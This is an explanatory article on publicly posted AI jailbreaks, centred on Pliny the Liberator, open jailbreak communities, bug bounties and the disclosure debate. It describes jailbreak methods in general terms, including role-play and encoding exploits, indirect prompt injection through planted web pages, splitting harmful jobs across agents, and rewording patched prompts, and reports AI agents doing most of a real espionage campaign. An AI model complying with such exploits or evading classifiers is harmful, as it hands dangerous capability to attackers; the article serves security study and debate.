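# Posting AI jailbreaks in public: Pliny the Liberator, open jailbreak communities and the dispute over disclosure

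## What a public jailbreak is and who posts them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies build their chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or malicious software. Users began looking for prompts that get around those refusals soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The name comes from the iPhone, which owners "jailbroke" to install apps that Apple had not approved.

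Some people who find a jailbreak keep it to themselves, some report it to the company, and others post it publicly. The best known of those who post them goes by Pliny the Liberator and has published jailbreaks for nearly every major AI model since 2023, often within hours of release. People who work on AI security disagree about whether posting jailbreaks publicly makes AI systems safer or just gives a tool to anyone who wants one, and much of the disagreement is about what a given jailbreak actually broke.

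### The safeguards a jailbreak may or may not defeat

A jailbreak prompt usually has two parts, which *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) calls the exploit and the payload. The payload is the forbidden request. The exploit is the text around it that gets the model to comply, perhaps by setting up a role-play or by moving the exchange into another language or a code. A universal jailbreak is an exploit that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours, while a narrow jailbreak unblocks only one specific behaviour. The difference matters for public posting because a universal jailbreak can circulate as a template that a stranger with no skill can use by filling in a request.

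In the simplest case, the exploit only has to get past refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline certain requests. Changing that training means retraining a very large model, which is slow and expensive. As Piet and colleagues point out, a model's refusals therefore often lag months behind the latest jailbreaks.

Many companies therefore add a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks prompts and outputs and blocks dangerous ones, whatever the main model would do. Classifiers need frequent updates, and they are small enough to make this practical. Piet and colleagues trained one on a month of jailbreaks from 2023 and then ran it on later ones. It missed 0.2% of them at first, but 5.5% after nine months. When the researchers retrained it every week on its own past labels, with no new human labelling, it missed only 0.3% and wrongly flagged about one harmless prompt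 in a thousand. That result probably overstates how well the defence works, because the researchers assumed an attacker who did not know about the classifier and did not try to beat it. This assumption is a poor fit for someone who probes each new model on the day it comes out.

The last layer is monitoring, in which the company searches its traffic for jailbreaks that have already worked. One method that Piet and colleagues tested cuts the exploit out of a suspicious prompt, attaches it to several other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers those too. If it does, the exploit is probably a universal jailbreak and a human analyst should look at it. The company can then retrain the classifier or act against the account, though the user already has the answer. Metz (2023) reported in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*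 that OpenAI's policy was to warn or suspend people who kept sending prompts that broke its rules, and sometimes to ban them.

A prompt can defeat one of these layers without defeating the others. Suppose someone posts a screenshot of a chatbot explaining how to pick a lock, a request it normally refuses. The refusal training has failed. But the company may never have trained a classifier to block questions about lock picking, in which case the screenshot is no evidence about the classifier that blocks questions about biological weapons. When Pliny claimed in June 2026 to have jailbroken Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, the company gave roughly this reply, arguing that the technique had not bypassed its core classifiers, according to Bansal in *Pliny the Liberator Claims Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak via Multi-Agent Prompting*.

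Pliny's experience suggests that the extra layers make a system harder to jailbreak. In a May 2024 interview with the technology news site VentureBeat, Pliny said that systems with strict content filters that wipe the whole conversation were among the hardest to jailbreak, and gave DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot as examples. Pliny ranked GPT-4o among the easiest.

### The first open communities

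People were sharing jailbreaks openly before Pliny took part. By early 2023 anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and a few university professors were trading prompts for ChatGPT and its rivals, and jailbreaking groups on Reddit and the chat platform Discord drew thousands of members. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that jailbreakers belonged to a long tradition of breaking new technology for fun, going back to the telephone hackers of the 1950s.

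Alex Albert, then a computer science student at the University of Washington, ran JailbreakChat, a central library of jailbreak prompts. The site collected prompts from Reddit and other forums, as well as Albert's own, and anyone could submit more. New prompts were listed after a brief check, and logged-in users voted them up if they worked and down if they failed. The site ranked prompts by upvotes minus downvotes, and users could change their votes later, so a jailbreak that stopped working could fall in the ranking. The votes were informative enough that Piet and colleagues later used archived copies of the site to reconstruct which jailbreaks were in circulation on each day of 2023. However, the votes recorded only whether a prompt got some answer out of the model, not whether the answer was accurate or would have helped anyone do harm.

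Many uses of these prompts were harmless. Albert used them to get better imitations of Hemingway, and Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used one to get a basketball prediction that ChatGPT would not otherwise give. Other prompts produced instructions for weapons. The prompts also quickly became less effective. Metz described a role-play prompt that got lock-picking instructions out of the original ChatGPT model but worked only occasionally on its successor, GPT-4.

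JailbreakChat lasted until 2024. In December 2025 Reddit banned its main forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks. The ban notice cited Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal running of the site. Members had no warning, according to PiunikaWeb (2025).

### Pliny the Liberator

Pliny posts on X as @elder_plinius. The pseudonym honours Pliny the Elder, the Roman naturalist who died after sailing towards the eruption of Vesuvius, and early coverage used the variant "Pliny the Prompter". The dates given for Pliny's start all fall in 2023, but they conflict. VentureBeat dated Pliny's Discord server to May 2023, but in the same article, published a year later, Pliny said the jailbreaking had begun about nine months earlier, which would be August. Pliny also recalled that the server's first members challenged one another to leak the instructions of custom GPTs, which OpenAI did not introduce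 until November 2023.

Pliny told VentureBeat in loose terms that the first step with a new model is to find out whether it will take on a role, how it writes poems and songs, whether it can translate or encode text, and what its system prompt might be. The system prompt is the vendor's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's message. Pliny posts the results on X, often under the heading "jailbreak alert", naming the company and the model and including screenshots of the output.

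Many of the prompts also go into L1B3RT4S, a public collection on the code-sharing site GitHub whose name is the Latin *libertas* with numerals in place of some letters. Stuart Millar, an AI engineer at the security company Rapid7, described it to the news site The Stack as "a battery of jail breaks" for different models. According to beam's *Is elder-plinius/L1B3RT4S still actively maintained?* (2026), a page from a site that tracks AI software, the collection had 18,851 stars in May 2026, 189 of them from the previous month. It had a single contributor, who had last changed it on February 17. Stars are bookmarks, so they indicate interest in the collection, not how often people use the prompts.

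A sister collection, CL4R1T4S, holds system prompts that Pliny and others have extracted from commercial products. The index Ecosyste.ms dates it to March 4, 2025 and recorded 1,346 stars seven weeks later. An undated profile, beam's *elder-plinius/CL4R1T4S*, put the count at about 26,000. Publishing a system prompt differs from publishing a jailbreak because the text alone does not get a model to do anything harmful, though it can help an attacker see the vendor's rules. The stated reason for the collection is transparency. elder-plinius wrote in *CL4R1T4S*, "In order to trust the output, one must understand the input."

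Two groups have formed around this work. BASI, the Discord server, began with Pliny and a handful of friends from X. It had grown to 40,000 members by the time Latent Space interviewed Pliny and a collaborator called John V for its podcast *Jailbreaking AGI*. Web Directions' *Jailbreaking AGI* dates the interview to December 16, 2025. The other group, BT6, is a collective of 28 hackers vetted for skill and integrity. Its members want the data from their work to be open and say they have turned down corporate jobs. The details about both groups, including their membership figures, are the groups' own account.

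The same is true of most of what Pliny has disclosed about money and dealings with the companies. In the 2024 interview, Pliny mentioned contract work that included some red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before hostile users do, but named no clients. Pliny said AI companies had been in touch and were "quite impressed". They had also sent a fair number of warnings, though no provider had banned Pliny as of that May. Press coverage has since been generous. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 849 transcript*, from a December 2025 technology podcast, the host introduced Pliny as a researcher who had yet to find an AI they could not jailbreak. How impressive that record is depends on which safeguards each jailbreak got past, which the short introduction left out.

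### One posting from start to finish

OpenAI presented GPT-4o, then its most capable model, at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on May 13, 2024. Pliny posted a jailbreak for it on X at 2:29 that afternoon. VentureBeat's reconstruction of the day does not mention a private report to OpenAI beforehand, and four hours would have left little time for one to have any effect.

The post contained the whole prompt, a short block of text that mixed odd strings of symbols with very specific instructions about the form of the reply and included a slot for the user's own question. Pliny and John V call this kind of prompt a "hard" jailbreak, a single template that works in one message. A "soft" jailbreak steers the model over many turns and takes more skill. Because a hard jailbreak needs only the template, anyone with access to GPT-4o could copy the text, paste it into ChatGPT and type in a request.

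The prompt worked, at least on the requests that VentureBeat described. ChatGPT would now write explicit song lyrics and attempt a diagnosis from an uploaded X-ray, both of which OpenAI had trained it to decline. Neither request is very dangerous, so these examples don't show how the model would have handled one that is.

Then OpenAI patched it. The article gives no date or details for the fix. But Pliny told VentureBeat that no Pliny jailbreak had ever been fully patched, and that when people complained a prompt had stopped working, a few retries or a couple of changed words would make it work again. Both accounts can be true, because a company can block a specific prompt, or make the model much less likely to comply with it, while the same trick still works in slightly different wording. The fix then stops casual users who only know how to paste a prompt, but not experts.

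### From GPT-4o to Claude Fable 5

Before targeting GPT-4o, Pliny had already jailbroken versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Phi, and had experimented with hiding instructions in images and in a single frame of video. Pliny later targeted other models as well.

Early in 2025, Pliny jailbroke Qwen 2.5-Max, a new model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with an eleven-word prompt. The prompt made the model use its search tool to fetch jailbreak instructions that Pliny had placed on public web pages months before. The model then produced obscene rap lyrics. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, told The Stack that this was indirect prompt injection, in which hostile instructions reach a model through material it retrieves rather than through the user's message. Although the lyrics were trivial, Simonovich thought the method was serious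 because an attacker could use it to plant a malicious software package and wait for a coding assistant to recommend it. Brandyn Murtagh, a professional bug hunter, credited Pliny with turning a mostly theoretical attack into a working demonstration.

The 2026 jailbreak posting that drew the most argument concerned Claude Fable 5. Anthropic contested the description in headlines such as Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026).

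### Ways to disclose a flaw

Long before chatbots, people who found flaws in software had to decide whom to tell first. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes without waiting for the vendor. A bug bounty is a vendor's programme that pays outsiders who report flaws, usually under confidentiality terms. In the spring of 2023, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, talked publicly about starting one in a message that shared one of Albert's jailbreak posts.

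Pliny usually practices full disclosure, as with GPT-4o, and has shown little interest in bounties. Pliny did not take part in a $30,000 bounty from Anthropic and, according to Latent Space, the disagreement was over a demand that the company release the data it collected from participants. Software disclosure rules are also hard to apply to AI models. Under coordinated disclosure, the timing of publication depends on when the flaw is fixed, and if Pliny is right that changing a few words revives most jailbreaks, it is hard to say when that has happened.

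Supporters of public posting say it is free, open testing that shows users how well safeguards work and pushes companies to improve them. Critics say it gives working tools to people who could not have built them and gives the company no chance to respond first. They also say posters often claim to have broken more than they did.

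## The case that public posting is useful pressure and unpaid testing

Supporters of public posting want different things from it. Some want better safeguards and think embarrassing companies is the quickest way to get them. Security engineers want a supply of real jailbreaks to test their own products with. Pliny thinks most of the safeguards are a waste of effort. These positions rest on different evidence, and some conflict.

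### Checking what companies claim

When a company releases a chatbot and calls it safe, outsiders can check only by trying to break it. Users found several ways around ChatGPT's refusals on the day OpenAI released it, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gathered them into one post. He concluded from them that training a model to refuse leaves the underlying ability in place, so someone will eventually find a way to reach it. Scott Alexander made a similar point that month in Astral Codex Ten. The research group Redwood Research had tried to train a story-writing model to avoid violence, but clever prompts could still make it write violent scenes. Alexander thought ChatGPT's users were now repeating that experiment in public.

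Mowshowitz still held this view in June 2026, writing that someone with enough skill and determination can jailbreak any usable model, and giving Pliny as the example. But Mowshowitz also wrote that a company can make jailbreaking harder and can catch people doing it, and defended the use of oversensitive classifiers until better ones exist. Mowshowitz draws a lesson from public jailbreaks but does not go as far as endorsing their posting. The 2022 post did reprint working prompts, which Mowshowitz evidently considered more instructive than dangerous at the time, when ChatGPT was a much weaker model than the ones Pliny targets now. Not every company has tolerated the posting. Another 2026 issue of the newsletter, thezvi's *AI #168*, lists an attempt by OpenAI to ban Pliny permanently.

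Public jailbreaks show customers and legislators weaknesses they didn't know about, which helps them decide how far to trust a product, even if the company already knew. OpenAI's staff must have expected someone to talk ChatGPT out of its rules, so the company may have been embarrassed by the posts but learned nothing from them. One suggestion during the argument over ChatGPT would let a company prove that it knew about an attack. Before launch, it would publish a cryptographic hash of each known attack, a short code that commits it to a text without revealing it. Once users found the attack, the company could release the text to show that it had already known.

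The argument works only against a claim that someone has made. Anthropic conceded in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that its new defence might not stop every universal jailbreak, so one more jailbreak doesn't refute the company. To correct Anthropic, a poster would have to show that the classifiers fail more often, or are easier to bypass, than the company said.

### "Security theater"

Pliny's own case for posting has little to do with improving safeguards. Pliny and John V see safeguards as what Latent Space called "security theater", measures that look protective but don't stop a determined attacker. In the interview, the host used the phrase, comparing safeguards to airport pat-downs, but it fits what Pliny had just said. Pliny's argument was that defenders have to block a growing space of possible prompts, while an attacker needs only one way through, and an experienced attacker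 who gets stuck will switch to another model. Pliny also thinks that each added layer makes a model less capable and less creative, and that companies accept this because guardrails help with publicity and business customers.

Pliny's case for posting jailbreaks rests on a belief about freedom of information. Pliny expects people to do more and more of their thinking with AI models, so that a limit on the model becomes a limit on the person using it. This belief is a reason to publish jailbreaks even if no company ever fixes anything. Pliny told Latent Space that what matters is how quickly people explore what the models can do, including things nobody has thought to look for, and a shared prompt lets more people explore.

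Pliny believes real safety work belongs in "meatspace", the physical world where harm happens. In their paid work, the pair look for holes in the system around a model, such as a way for an AI agent that knows someone's credit card number to leak it, and they advise clients to fix that system before retraining the model. Pliny says they try to avoid contracts that involve restricting a model's personality.

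Their best example is an attack that no single refusal would stop. While experimenting with a version of Claude that could operate a computer, Pliny noticed that one jailbroken model could split a harmful job into small pieces and hand them to other agents, which did the work because each piece looked innocent. Pliny compared them to builders who each make one part of a pyramid without knowing about the secret chamber. John V said that Pliny posted a warning about this eleven months before Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding agent in just this way. If so, it was a good warning, and it supports the view that a company has to watch the whole system. Such a warning would also be useful without a working prompt.

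"Theater" is too strong a word for guardrails, though. Xander Davies, whose team tests models' safeguards, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the team had jailbroken every model it had tried. But Davies also said that resistance to jailbreaks had improved, more because of effort and investment than because the models had become smarter. Safeguards that were only for show would not get harder to beat when a company spent more on them. Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI gave a reason for the improvement in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. Gleave's team can usually jailbreak the model itself, but finds it very hard to stop the model from mentioning the harmful task. The separate monitors that companies now add can detect those mentions.

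Pliny's point about switching models is harder to answer. It holds whenever a comparable model with weaker safeguards is available, and according to the interview's show notes, open models are close behind closed ones. But it doesn't hold when the guarded model can do something dangerous that the others can't, which is also when its safeguards matter most.

It is also hard for supporters to argue both that posting strengthens a guardrail and that the same guardrail is pointless. If guardrails do nothing for safety, then pressing companies to improve them does nothing for safety either.

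### Whether publication gets a jailbreak fixed

People who want stronger guardrails often argue that publishing a jailbreak gets it fixed, whereas a secret one keeps working. *Testing ways to bypass ChatGPT's safety features* gave this some early support. Within a week of ChatGPT's release, it reported that OpenAI seemed to have blocked one of the first methods to circulate, though the block was only partial and the writer soon got around it.

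The best evidence comes from *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023. Users had labelled 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, nearly four in five of which shared only one. Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites about 23 days later. From September 2023, the websites supplied more than 75% of the jailbreaks.

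Some people tried to prevent this spread. One family of similar prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and the researchers found Discord users asking one another not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. This is good evidence for part of the supporters' argument, because the people who most wanted a jailbreak to last believed that it would stop working if it were made public.

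It isn't clear that they were right. Five of the prompts got answers to forbidden questions more than 95% of the time from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. To see whether OpenAI was catching up, Shen and colleagues ran prompts from the most widespread families on three dated versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Average success | Success of the most effective prompts |
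|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 10.3% | 47.7% |

A large fix arrived after most of a year in which anyone could copy a working prompt. OpenAI had not announced it, and may have learned about the prompts from public forums, its own traffic or both.

The fix was also shallow. The November model refused to answer even a harmless question, such as what 1 + 1 is, when the researchers attached one of the old jailbreaks to it. This suggests that it had learned to recognise the template rather than the harm. When the researchers added typing errors to 10% of the words, the success rate of the most effective prompts rose from 47.7% back to 85.7%. This fits Pliny's claim that small changes make a patched prompt work again.

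If secrecy protects jailbreaks, those shared less widely should have kept working longer. Shen and colleagues also tested a sample of less widespread prompts, and three of them still worked more than 80% of the time in November. Two came from Discord and one from FlowGPT, a public website. The supporters would predict this result, but three prompts are far too few to establish that secrecy was the reason.

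Shen and colleagues privately sent their findings to OpenAI, three other model developers and FlowGPT. By the time they submitted the paper, only LMSYS, one of the developers, had acknowledged the report, although they also mention that FlowGPT was investigating. Someone who reported a jailbreak privately in 2023 and heard nothing back might reasonably have concluded that a public post would get more attention.

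### A shared supply of tests

A public jailbreak can remain useful after it stops working, because other people can use it to build tests. Piet and colleagues relied on public jailbreaks to study how detectors age. Privacy restrictions kept them from using real traffic from AI companies, which would have been ideal, so they used archived copies of JailbreakChat and the collection from Shen and colleagues. Their dataset had about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones from February to December 2023. They needed dated prompts to measure how quickly a detector becomes outdated.

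The detector retrained every week also did much better than PromptGuard, a ready-made detector. When both were set to wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, while PromptGuard missed 13.1%. Part of that gap may come from training and testing on the same kinds of public prompt. About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts came from combining just 76 exploits with different harmful requests. The public material also needed a lot of cleaning. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 2,674 supposed jailbreaks from the Shen collection, and only about a third of them were universal. Many of the rest were role-plays written for a single purpose.

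Developers can use Pliny's prompts more directly. Promptfoo's *Pliny prompt injections for LLMs* describes a plugin for the company's testing tool that downloads prompts from the L1B3RT4S collection and sends a random selection (five by default) to the developer's own system. It then checks whether the system refuses them or otherwise handles them properly. This gives a small company a free test that it probably couldn't have written itself. John V told Latent Space that several AI security startups also scrape the BASI server to build their products, but he did not name them.

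Some researchers doubt that collecting more jailbreaks teaches anyone much. *Do not write jailbreak papers*, published in ICLR Blogposts, argues that academics compete for slightly higher success rates when they should be looking for new kinds of vulnerability. By that standard, the hundredth role-play prompt is of little interest. But an old jailbreak that still works is useful to a company testing its product, because it shows that the product fails today.

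The bigger weakness of public tests is that the companies being tested can train on them. Pliny says Anthropic trained heavily against one of the older templates. Pliny also believes companies have trained on L1B3RT4S so much that a decorative divider from its prompts now turns up in unrelated WhatsApp messages. A model might therefore pass promptfoo's test because it has learned those particular prompts, much as the November version of GPT-3.5 refused to do a sum. A failure on a public prompt is much more informative than a pass, because the company has had every chance to prepare for it.

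### Who gets to see the results

Companies also pay outsiders to attack their models, then decide how much of what they learn to make public. The clearest dispute over this concerned Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, safety classifiers trained on artificial examples. Anthropic lists the kinds of content it allows and forbids, and its model Claude uses the list to generate a large set of sample prompts and answers. Anthropic reported that 86% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks succeeded against a version of Claude without the classifiers, compared with 4.4% with them.

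Anthropic first tested a prototype through a bug bounty, offering up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that made the model answer all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic required a universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed a worrying gap.

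On February 3, 2025, Anthropic opened a revised version to the public. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and had to pass each one before moving on to the next. An automated grader compared each answer with what a model without safeguards had produced. By the time the challenge closed a week later, 339 people had passed at least the first question, and participants had spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

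Pliny joined on the first day with a modified version of an old template. By Pliny's account, it worked for about four levels, and then the page stopped showing new questions. Pliny kept resubmitting the same answer, and the grader kept accepting it until the final message appeared. Pliny posted a recording on X and explained what had happened. VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks* reported the same day that a bug had let Pliny and others advance without jailbreaking the model. Anthropic fixed the bug and said that nobody had won yet.

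Pliny, now back at the first level, asked what the incentive was to start again and whether Anthropic would publish the data it was collecting from the community for free. On February 5, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The company did not agree to publish the data, so Pliny did not resume.

The system held for five days, and then four entrants got through all eight levels in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* by HackerOne, which ran the bounty with Anthropic. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. That averages about $15 an hour across all participants, but nearly all of them tested the system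 for no pay.

Some of Pliny's complaints about the challenge hold up better than others. The bug was real, and posting about it publicly got it fixed quickly. Pliny also called the grader unreliable. Anthropic later found that the grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question, but that regrading would have changed the result for only 0.26% of all submissions. One of the podcast's hosts suggested that Anthropic had changed the rules after launch by requiring the same jailbreak for all eight levels, but VentureBeat's launch-day article already mentions that requirement.

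The most serious demand is for open data. Anthropic published the number of people who passed each level, the winners' names and a general description of the techniques that worked, such as codes and role-play, but it didn't publish the chats. Outsiders therefore can't check its decisions about which jailbreaks counted as universal, or train their own classifiers on the attacks. But some of the chats contain detailed answers about chemical weapons and the prompts that produced them, so publishing them unedited would be reckless. Pliny left room for a compromise in the Latent Space interview, saying that the data could come out after a delay and that keeping it from a hostile country would be fine. Anthropic could largely meet the demand by releasing the prompts without the answers, once it had dealt with the attacks.

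Anthropic could reply that it can improve its defences without publishing the chats. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version that costs far less to run and refuses far fewer harmless requests. The next bounty, unlike the challenge, was invite-only. Anthropic said this was so that it could respond to submissions promptly (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). That is reasonable, but it excludes people. The open challenge produced a universal jailbreak and the earlier bounty didn't, although the comparison isn't fair because the prototype tested in that bounty was stricter and refused too many harmless questions.

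HackAPrompt 2.0, a public competition in manipulating AI models, took the opposite approach to sharing data. It included a track built around Pliny, who agreed on the single condition that the organisers publish the dataset, and who says that they did. A competition organiser has less to lose from publishing than a company whose own product is under attack. "We're open source up until we can't be," said John V of BT6, explaining that the group pushes for open data but accepts secrecy when a company insists on it and the alternative is no access to its newest technology.

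## The case that public posting aids misuse, skips disclosure and exaggerates

Critics complain about misuse, disclosure and exaggeration, and they can be right about one and wrong about another. For example, a prompt might be too weak to interest any criminal but still deserve a private report, and a silly demonstration might accompany a prompt that is dangerous.

### Whether criminals use published jailbreaks

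Criminals want jailbreaks. When the security company Sophos examined four criminal forums in the early days of chatbots, many of the posts about language models dealt with jailbreaks, some of which came from outside the forums. According to Cisco Talos, a security research group, many criminals try to jailbreak mainstream models because they lack the resources to run an uncensored one and because sellers of criminal chatbots often cheat their customers. The chatbots on sale may themselves be ordinary models. Researchers at Cato Networks concluded that recent versions of one, WormGPT, were existing models that criminals had adapted, according to The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025*.

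The trade was still going in June 2026. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026), by the security company ZeroFox, quoted a forum user who said that Telegram channels were selling cheap jailbreak prompts. Another user, a Russian speaker, claimed to have got around Claude Fable 5's limits on hacking topics within a day of its release, and gave away the complete jailbreak with an explanation. ZeroFox did not report testing the jailbreak and did not mention Pliny. If the claim was true, criminals had their own jailbreak for the model almost immediately.

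No public report appears to trace a crime to one of Pliny's prompts. Criminals could still be using them undetected, because anyone can reword a prompt before using it, and usually only the AI company can see the chat logs. But the companies publish accounts of the misuse they catch, which give some idea of what attackers rely on.

The best-known case is the one John V compared with Pliny's early warning. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group's software divided each attack among copies of Claude, much as Pliny had described, and Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The operators told Claude they worked for real security firms and were testing defences.

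Anthropic mentions no published jailbreak in its account. The group used a cover story, a custom framework and mostly standard open-source hacking tools, and there is no sign it had read Pliny's warning. A state-backed team can write its own jailbreaks, so the case is poor evidence about the unskilled users critics have in mind.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers with far fewer resources. In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist used stolen access keys to take about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions. Anthropic wrote that even a year earlier, campaigns like this would have required many skilled operators. It attributed the change to the models' own skill and also pointed to attack frameworks that anyone can download. This supports the critics' general point that free tools help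 unskilled attackers, although these tools were programs for running attacks rather than jailbreak prompts.

Anthropic also found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models up to August 2026, two months after people began publicly claiming to have jailbroken Fable 5. However, the company could report only what it detected, and in June the US government had ordered it to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5.

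### An experiment with novices

A jailbreak is dangerous to the extent that it gives its user uplift, meaning harmful capability beyond what existing tools and public information already provide. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured uplift in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The volunteers got safety training but no instructions for the tasks. About half could use the internet but not AI. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off, which put them roughly in the position of someone with a working jailbreak.

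Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. This is the best available evidence for the view that critics exaggerate the danger of a posted prompt.

However, the trial was too small to rule out a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Most of the finer measures favoured AI. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made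 success less likely, to 2.62.

The models have also changed since the trial, in which they often gave the wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues noted that newer biology tools make far fewer such errors, and they warned against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial's result is even less informative about hacking. A novice in a laboratory has to learn to keep cells alive by hand, whereas a cyberattack happens on a computer, where a model can do the work itself, as happened with both the espionage group and the hacktivist. The trial is a fair reason to doubt that a posted prompt could have turned a novice into a virologist in 2025, but it doesn't show that a prompt that unlocks a strong hacking model in 2026 would be harmless.

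### What a private report buys

Suppose a researcher finds a bug in a web browser. Under coordinated disclosure, the browser's maker can write a patch while few attackers know about the bug, and the publication deadline keeps the company from delaying a fix. Once the details are published, anyone who has installed the update is safe from that bug.

For ordinary software this works fairly well. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes flaws from researchers to vendors, gives vendors 120 days. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, reports that the median fix in a sample of the Initiative's cases took 96 to 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome team took a median of 44 days in 2025. But the system depends on someone having time to fix the flaws. When finders sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers, the maintainers fixed only 5 to 26% of them.

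Some flaws in AI products have been handled the same way. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes how an eavesdropper can guess the topic of an encrypted chat from the pattern of its traffic. The researchers told 28 providers in June 2025, and OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had put defences in place by October. Other providers declined or never answered. The researchers published in November.

Disclosure to developers suits jailbreaks less well, partly because there is often no single flaw to report. For *ADVERSA* (2026), a researcher jailbroke models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and notified none of the companies, reasoning that the framings that had worked were already widely known. The researcher still withheld the exact prompts from the paper, because a precise template could help attackers without doing much for research. Critics of Pliny can likewise argue that a general method may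 be common knowledge while the polished text that makes it work for a beginner is not.

Jailbreaks may also have no clear fix. In April 2025, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, published *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, a notice about two jailbreaks that affected several companies' chatbots. DeepSeek replied that it would keep improving its model's protection. That is a reasonable response, but it gives someone who finds a jailbreak no date after which it is safe to publish.

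A finder could still agree to a fixed delay, say 90 days, to give the company time to fix what it can. Even the shallow fix that Shen and colleagues documented roughly halved the success rate of the best prompts for people who could only paste them, and those people gain the most when someone posts a template. This is probably the critics' best argument for delay, and it holds even if the patch is imperfect.

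Delay is possible only if someone at the company accepts the report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a survey of 264 AI vendors, found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly addressed AI security in their policies. In late 2023, a vendor told the Zero Day Initiative that its bug bounty did not cover a way around its model's image rules, though it would pass the report on. The Zero Day Initiative, whose business is private reporting, published the flaw the same month.

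The large AI companies now have channels for reporting jailbreaks, but their responses vary. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its policy for assigning public catalogue numbers to security flaws, and directs people to separate safety channels. One research team that reported a jailbreak in the spring of 2026 heard back from OpenAI within days but got no meaningful feedback from Anthropic's user-safety address, according to *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026). Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. People who post jailbreaks publicly therefore have less reason to say there is nobody to tell at the biggest vendors, although this is still true of many smaller ones.

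### When someone else finds it too

Keeping a jailbreak private gains less time if someone else is about to find it. One researcher, who described a universal jailbreak only at a high level, had independently reached an approach similar to one of Pliny's. When two people find the same weakness independently, a hostile third person may well have found it too.

Software maintainers have had a similar argument about AI tools that find bugs. Some argue that if anyone can ask a model to find the same flaw, there is little point in keeping it secret while they fix it. Jeremy Stanley objected on a security mailing list that public models are slow and expensive, so the claim amounts to saying that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money. Stanley still advises colleagues to avoid secrecy unless they need it.

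The argument that someone else will soon rediscover a jailbreak works better against long delays in posting it than against any delay at all. Even if another expert finds a similar prompt next week, the thousands of people who couldn't write one still won't have it unless somebody posts it.

Someone who finds a jailbreak can also publish a warning and withhold the working text. *ADVERSA* does this and offers the full material to other researchers on request. But small companies then lose a free test.

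### Models that nobody can recall

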